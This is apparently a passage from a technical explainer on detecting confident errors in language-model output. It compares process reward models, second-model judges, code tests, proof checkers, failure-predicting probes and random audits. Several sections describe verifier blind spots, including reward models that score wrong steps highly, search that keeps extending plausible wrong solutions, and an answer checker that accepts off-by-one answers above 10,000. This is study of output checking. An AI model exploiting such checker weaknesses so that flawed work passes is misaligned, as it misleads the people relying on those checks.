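A process reward model, like the one that ranks beams in Entropy-Gated Branching, can score each step as soon as it is complete, but this requires running a second model over every step.

Many process reward models learn from resampling. A language model continues from each step many times, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that these models therefore measure whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step itself is correct.

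*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) includes an example in which such a reward model gives a high score to the claim that 481 is prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. This can happen if the language model often corrects the claim later. In another example, the reward model gives a low score to a correct conversion of 212 in base three to 23, presumably because the language model tended to go wrong afterwards.

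These labels could still help with confident errors. If nearly every continuation of the car wash question ends in WALK, even the bare question gets a low label. A reward model trained on many such examples could give a low score from the start, even though the entropy of the answer is close to zero there. But someone would have to supply the right answers for training, and the reward model would have to recognise new questions with the same kind of trap.

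Process reward models often miss subtle mistakes. Pandit and colleagues had experts grade 1,860 steps from solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for olympiad problems, then tested 29 verifiers on them. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an older and easier benchmark, but 37.3 on these solutions. It accepted about 90% of the correct steps and flagged only about 22% of the wrong ones, as calculated from its two published scores for judging individual steps. By the same calculation, GPT-5, which judged the steps by reasoning about them in text, flagged at least 79% of the wrong ones.

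Overrated steps are a particular problem when a program uses a reward model's scores to search for the best solution. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) warns that the search may keep extending a plausible but wrong solution because its steps score well.

### A second model's opinion

A second model can answer the question itself or judge the first model's reasoning. Either way, its usefulness depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first model.

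Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, and a second model also gets 200 of them wrong. The program raises an alarm when the two disagree. Suppose also that whenever both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

| Second model | Wrong on both models' questions | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes independent mistakes | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| Makes mostly the same mistakes | 160 | 40 | 40 |

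The two checkers are equally accurate, but one catches four times as many of the first model's errors. A designer therefore has to measure how often a checker repeats those errors, as well as how accurate it is.

Different models' errors overlap heavily on the car wash question. Of the six other models that Li, Zhang and colleagues measured, only GPT-OSS-120B would disagree with Qwen3-8B's answer if used to check it.

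Language models have a similar weakness when they judge arguments. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges of competition proofs that human experts had graded. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on correct and flawed proofs, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Guessing would score 50%. When GPT-OSS-120B accepted a flawed proof, it sometimes repeated the faulty reasoning. In other cases, it filled a gap with its own argument and treated the proof as complete.

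Different instructions can make a single model's checks more independent. Naik and colleagues developed 12 prompts that direct the judge to different aspects of a proof, such as its use of theorems or the logic between steps. For 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one prompt led GPT-OSS-120B to the actual error, while the strictest prompt alone found 108. The model could evidently recognise most of these errors when prompted to look in the right place.

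The prompts were less impressive as a finished detector because the researchers had tuned them on those same 140 proofs, and some prompts rejected as many as 37.3% of the correct ones. A revised set of 12 calls, which accepts a proof if at least eight approve it, raised the balanced accuracy of the smaller models by up to 9.1 points, but each check uses about 12 times as much compute.

### Running code and checking proofs

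A software test runs a program and compares its output with the expected result, so the code passes or fails regardless of whether the model gave it a probability of 0.5 or 0.999. To measure how much testing adds, Campos and colleagues compared two models' judgements of their own code with test results. The models' balanced accuracy was only 57% to 74%.

Tests require an environment that can run the code and someone to write the expected results. They can also miss errors in cases they don't cover. If the model writes its own tests, it may misread the task the same way in both the code and the tests, which makes the tests a much less independent check.

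A proof checker applies fixed logical rules to every step of a proof written in a formal language, so it rejects any invalid step, however confident the model was. But the formal statement may differ from the question the user asked, and someone still has to compare the two. If the model that wrote the proof makes that comparison, a misunderstanding of the question may go unnoticed.

Even simple checking programs contain errors. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) examines programs that compare a model's final answer with the correct one. One of them tolerates larger errors for larger numbers, so it rejects answers that are off by one when the number is below 10,000 but accepts all of them from 10,000 upwards, such as 10,001 in place of 10,000.

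For many everyday questions, there is no program or test we can run to check the answer. A planning program could reject the advice to walk to the car wash only if someone had specified that the car must be there, which is the fact the models overlooked.

### Deciding before the model answers

A program can also predict from the question alone whether the model will fail, and choose longer reasoning or a better model in advance. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations a model computes after processing a question. They used these predictions to choose between models, and matched the accuracy of the best single model on MATH at up to 70% lower cost.

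The probe's predictions became worse as the model reasoned more. For GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics, accuracy rose from 86.6% at low reasoning effort to 92.0% at high effort, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe scored 0.76 at high effort, so the information wasn't entirely lost. Still, a router that works well for quick answers may be poor at predicting the errors that remain after long reasoning.

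A router should also learn from the model's own failures rather than from human difficulty ratings. The car wash question is easy for people, so a router trained on human ratings would probably send it to fast mode. The probes predicted human ratings much better than they predicted the model's own success rate, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 against 0.40 to 0.64. But Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did.

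Those failures have to resemble the questions the router will see. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia that also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, but were close to chance on grade-school mathematics. Results can be much better within a single type of task. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.881 on 444 programming tasks, compared with 0.657 for predictions based on prompt length.

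### How deployed models choose their effort

Claude models adjust how much they reason within an effort level set by the developer. At the default level, high, the model almost always reasons before answering, even when it would otherwise have answered quickly with no sign of doubt, so an entropy trigger is less necessary. At lower levels, a question that looks simple may get no extra reasoning. Reasoning is not guaranteed to correct a confident error at any level.

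### Checks that ignore confidence

A designer can also have answers checked regardless of the model's confidence, for instance every answer in a high-risk category or a random sample of all answers. Random checks catch confident errors at the same rate as low-confidence ones. They are inefficient for finding errors, but they can show how many the trigger misses.

The trigger from jonahsamost's experiment, applied to 1,000 answers of which 200 are wrong, flags 130 answers and misses 144 errors among the other 870. A thorough check of a random tenth of those 870 would find about 14 errors, which would suggest that the trigger missed about 140. Without such a check, the designer would have no estimate of the errors among the unflagged answers.

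The table compares the options. Costs are in addition to the model's first answer.

| Signal | Earliest point of use | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | After several complete answers | One full answer per sample | Wrong answers that the model repeats |
| Error probe | After the question, or at any later token | Labelled examples and access to hidden states; little computation | New kinds of task; differences between attempts at one question |
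| Ten-token check | After each short draft | Several drafts, plus about 12% of the drafting time | Errors that appear in every draft |
| Process reward model | After each step | A second model reads every step | Plausible wrong steps |
| Second model | After the answer, or after a step | Another answer or judgement | Mistakes that both models make |
| Running code | Once there is code to run | Tests and a safe environment | Cases that the tests leave out |
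| Proof checker | Once there is a formal proof | Writing the proof in a formal language | A formal statement that doesn't match the question |
| Difficulty prediction | Before the first token | Labelled examples; little computation | Questions that look easy |
| Scheduled check | Whenever the designer chooses | A full check of every selected answer | Answers outside the selection, and the check's own errors |
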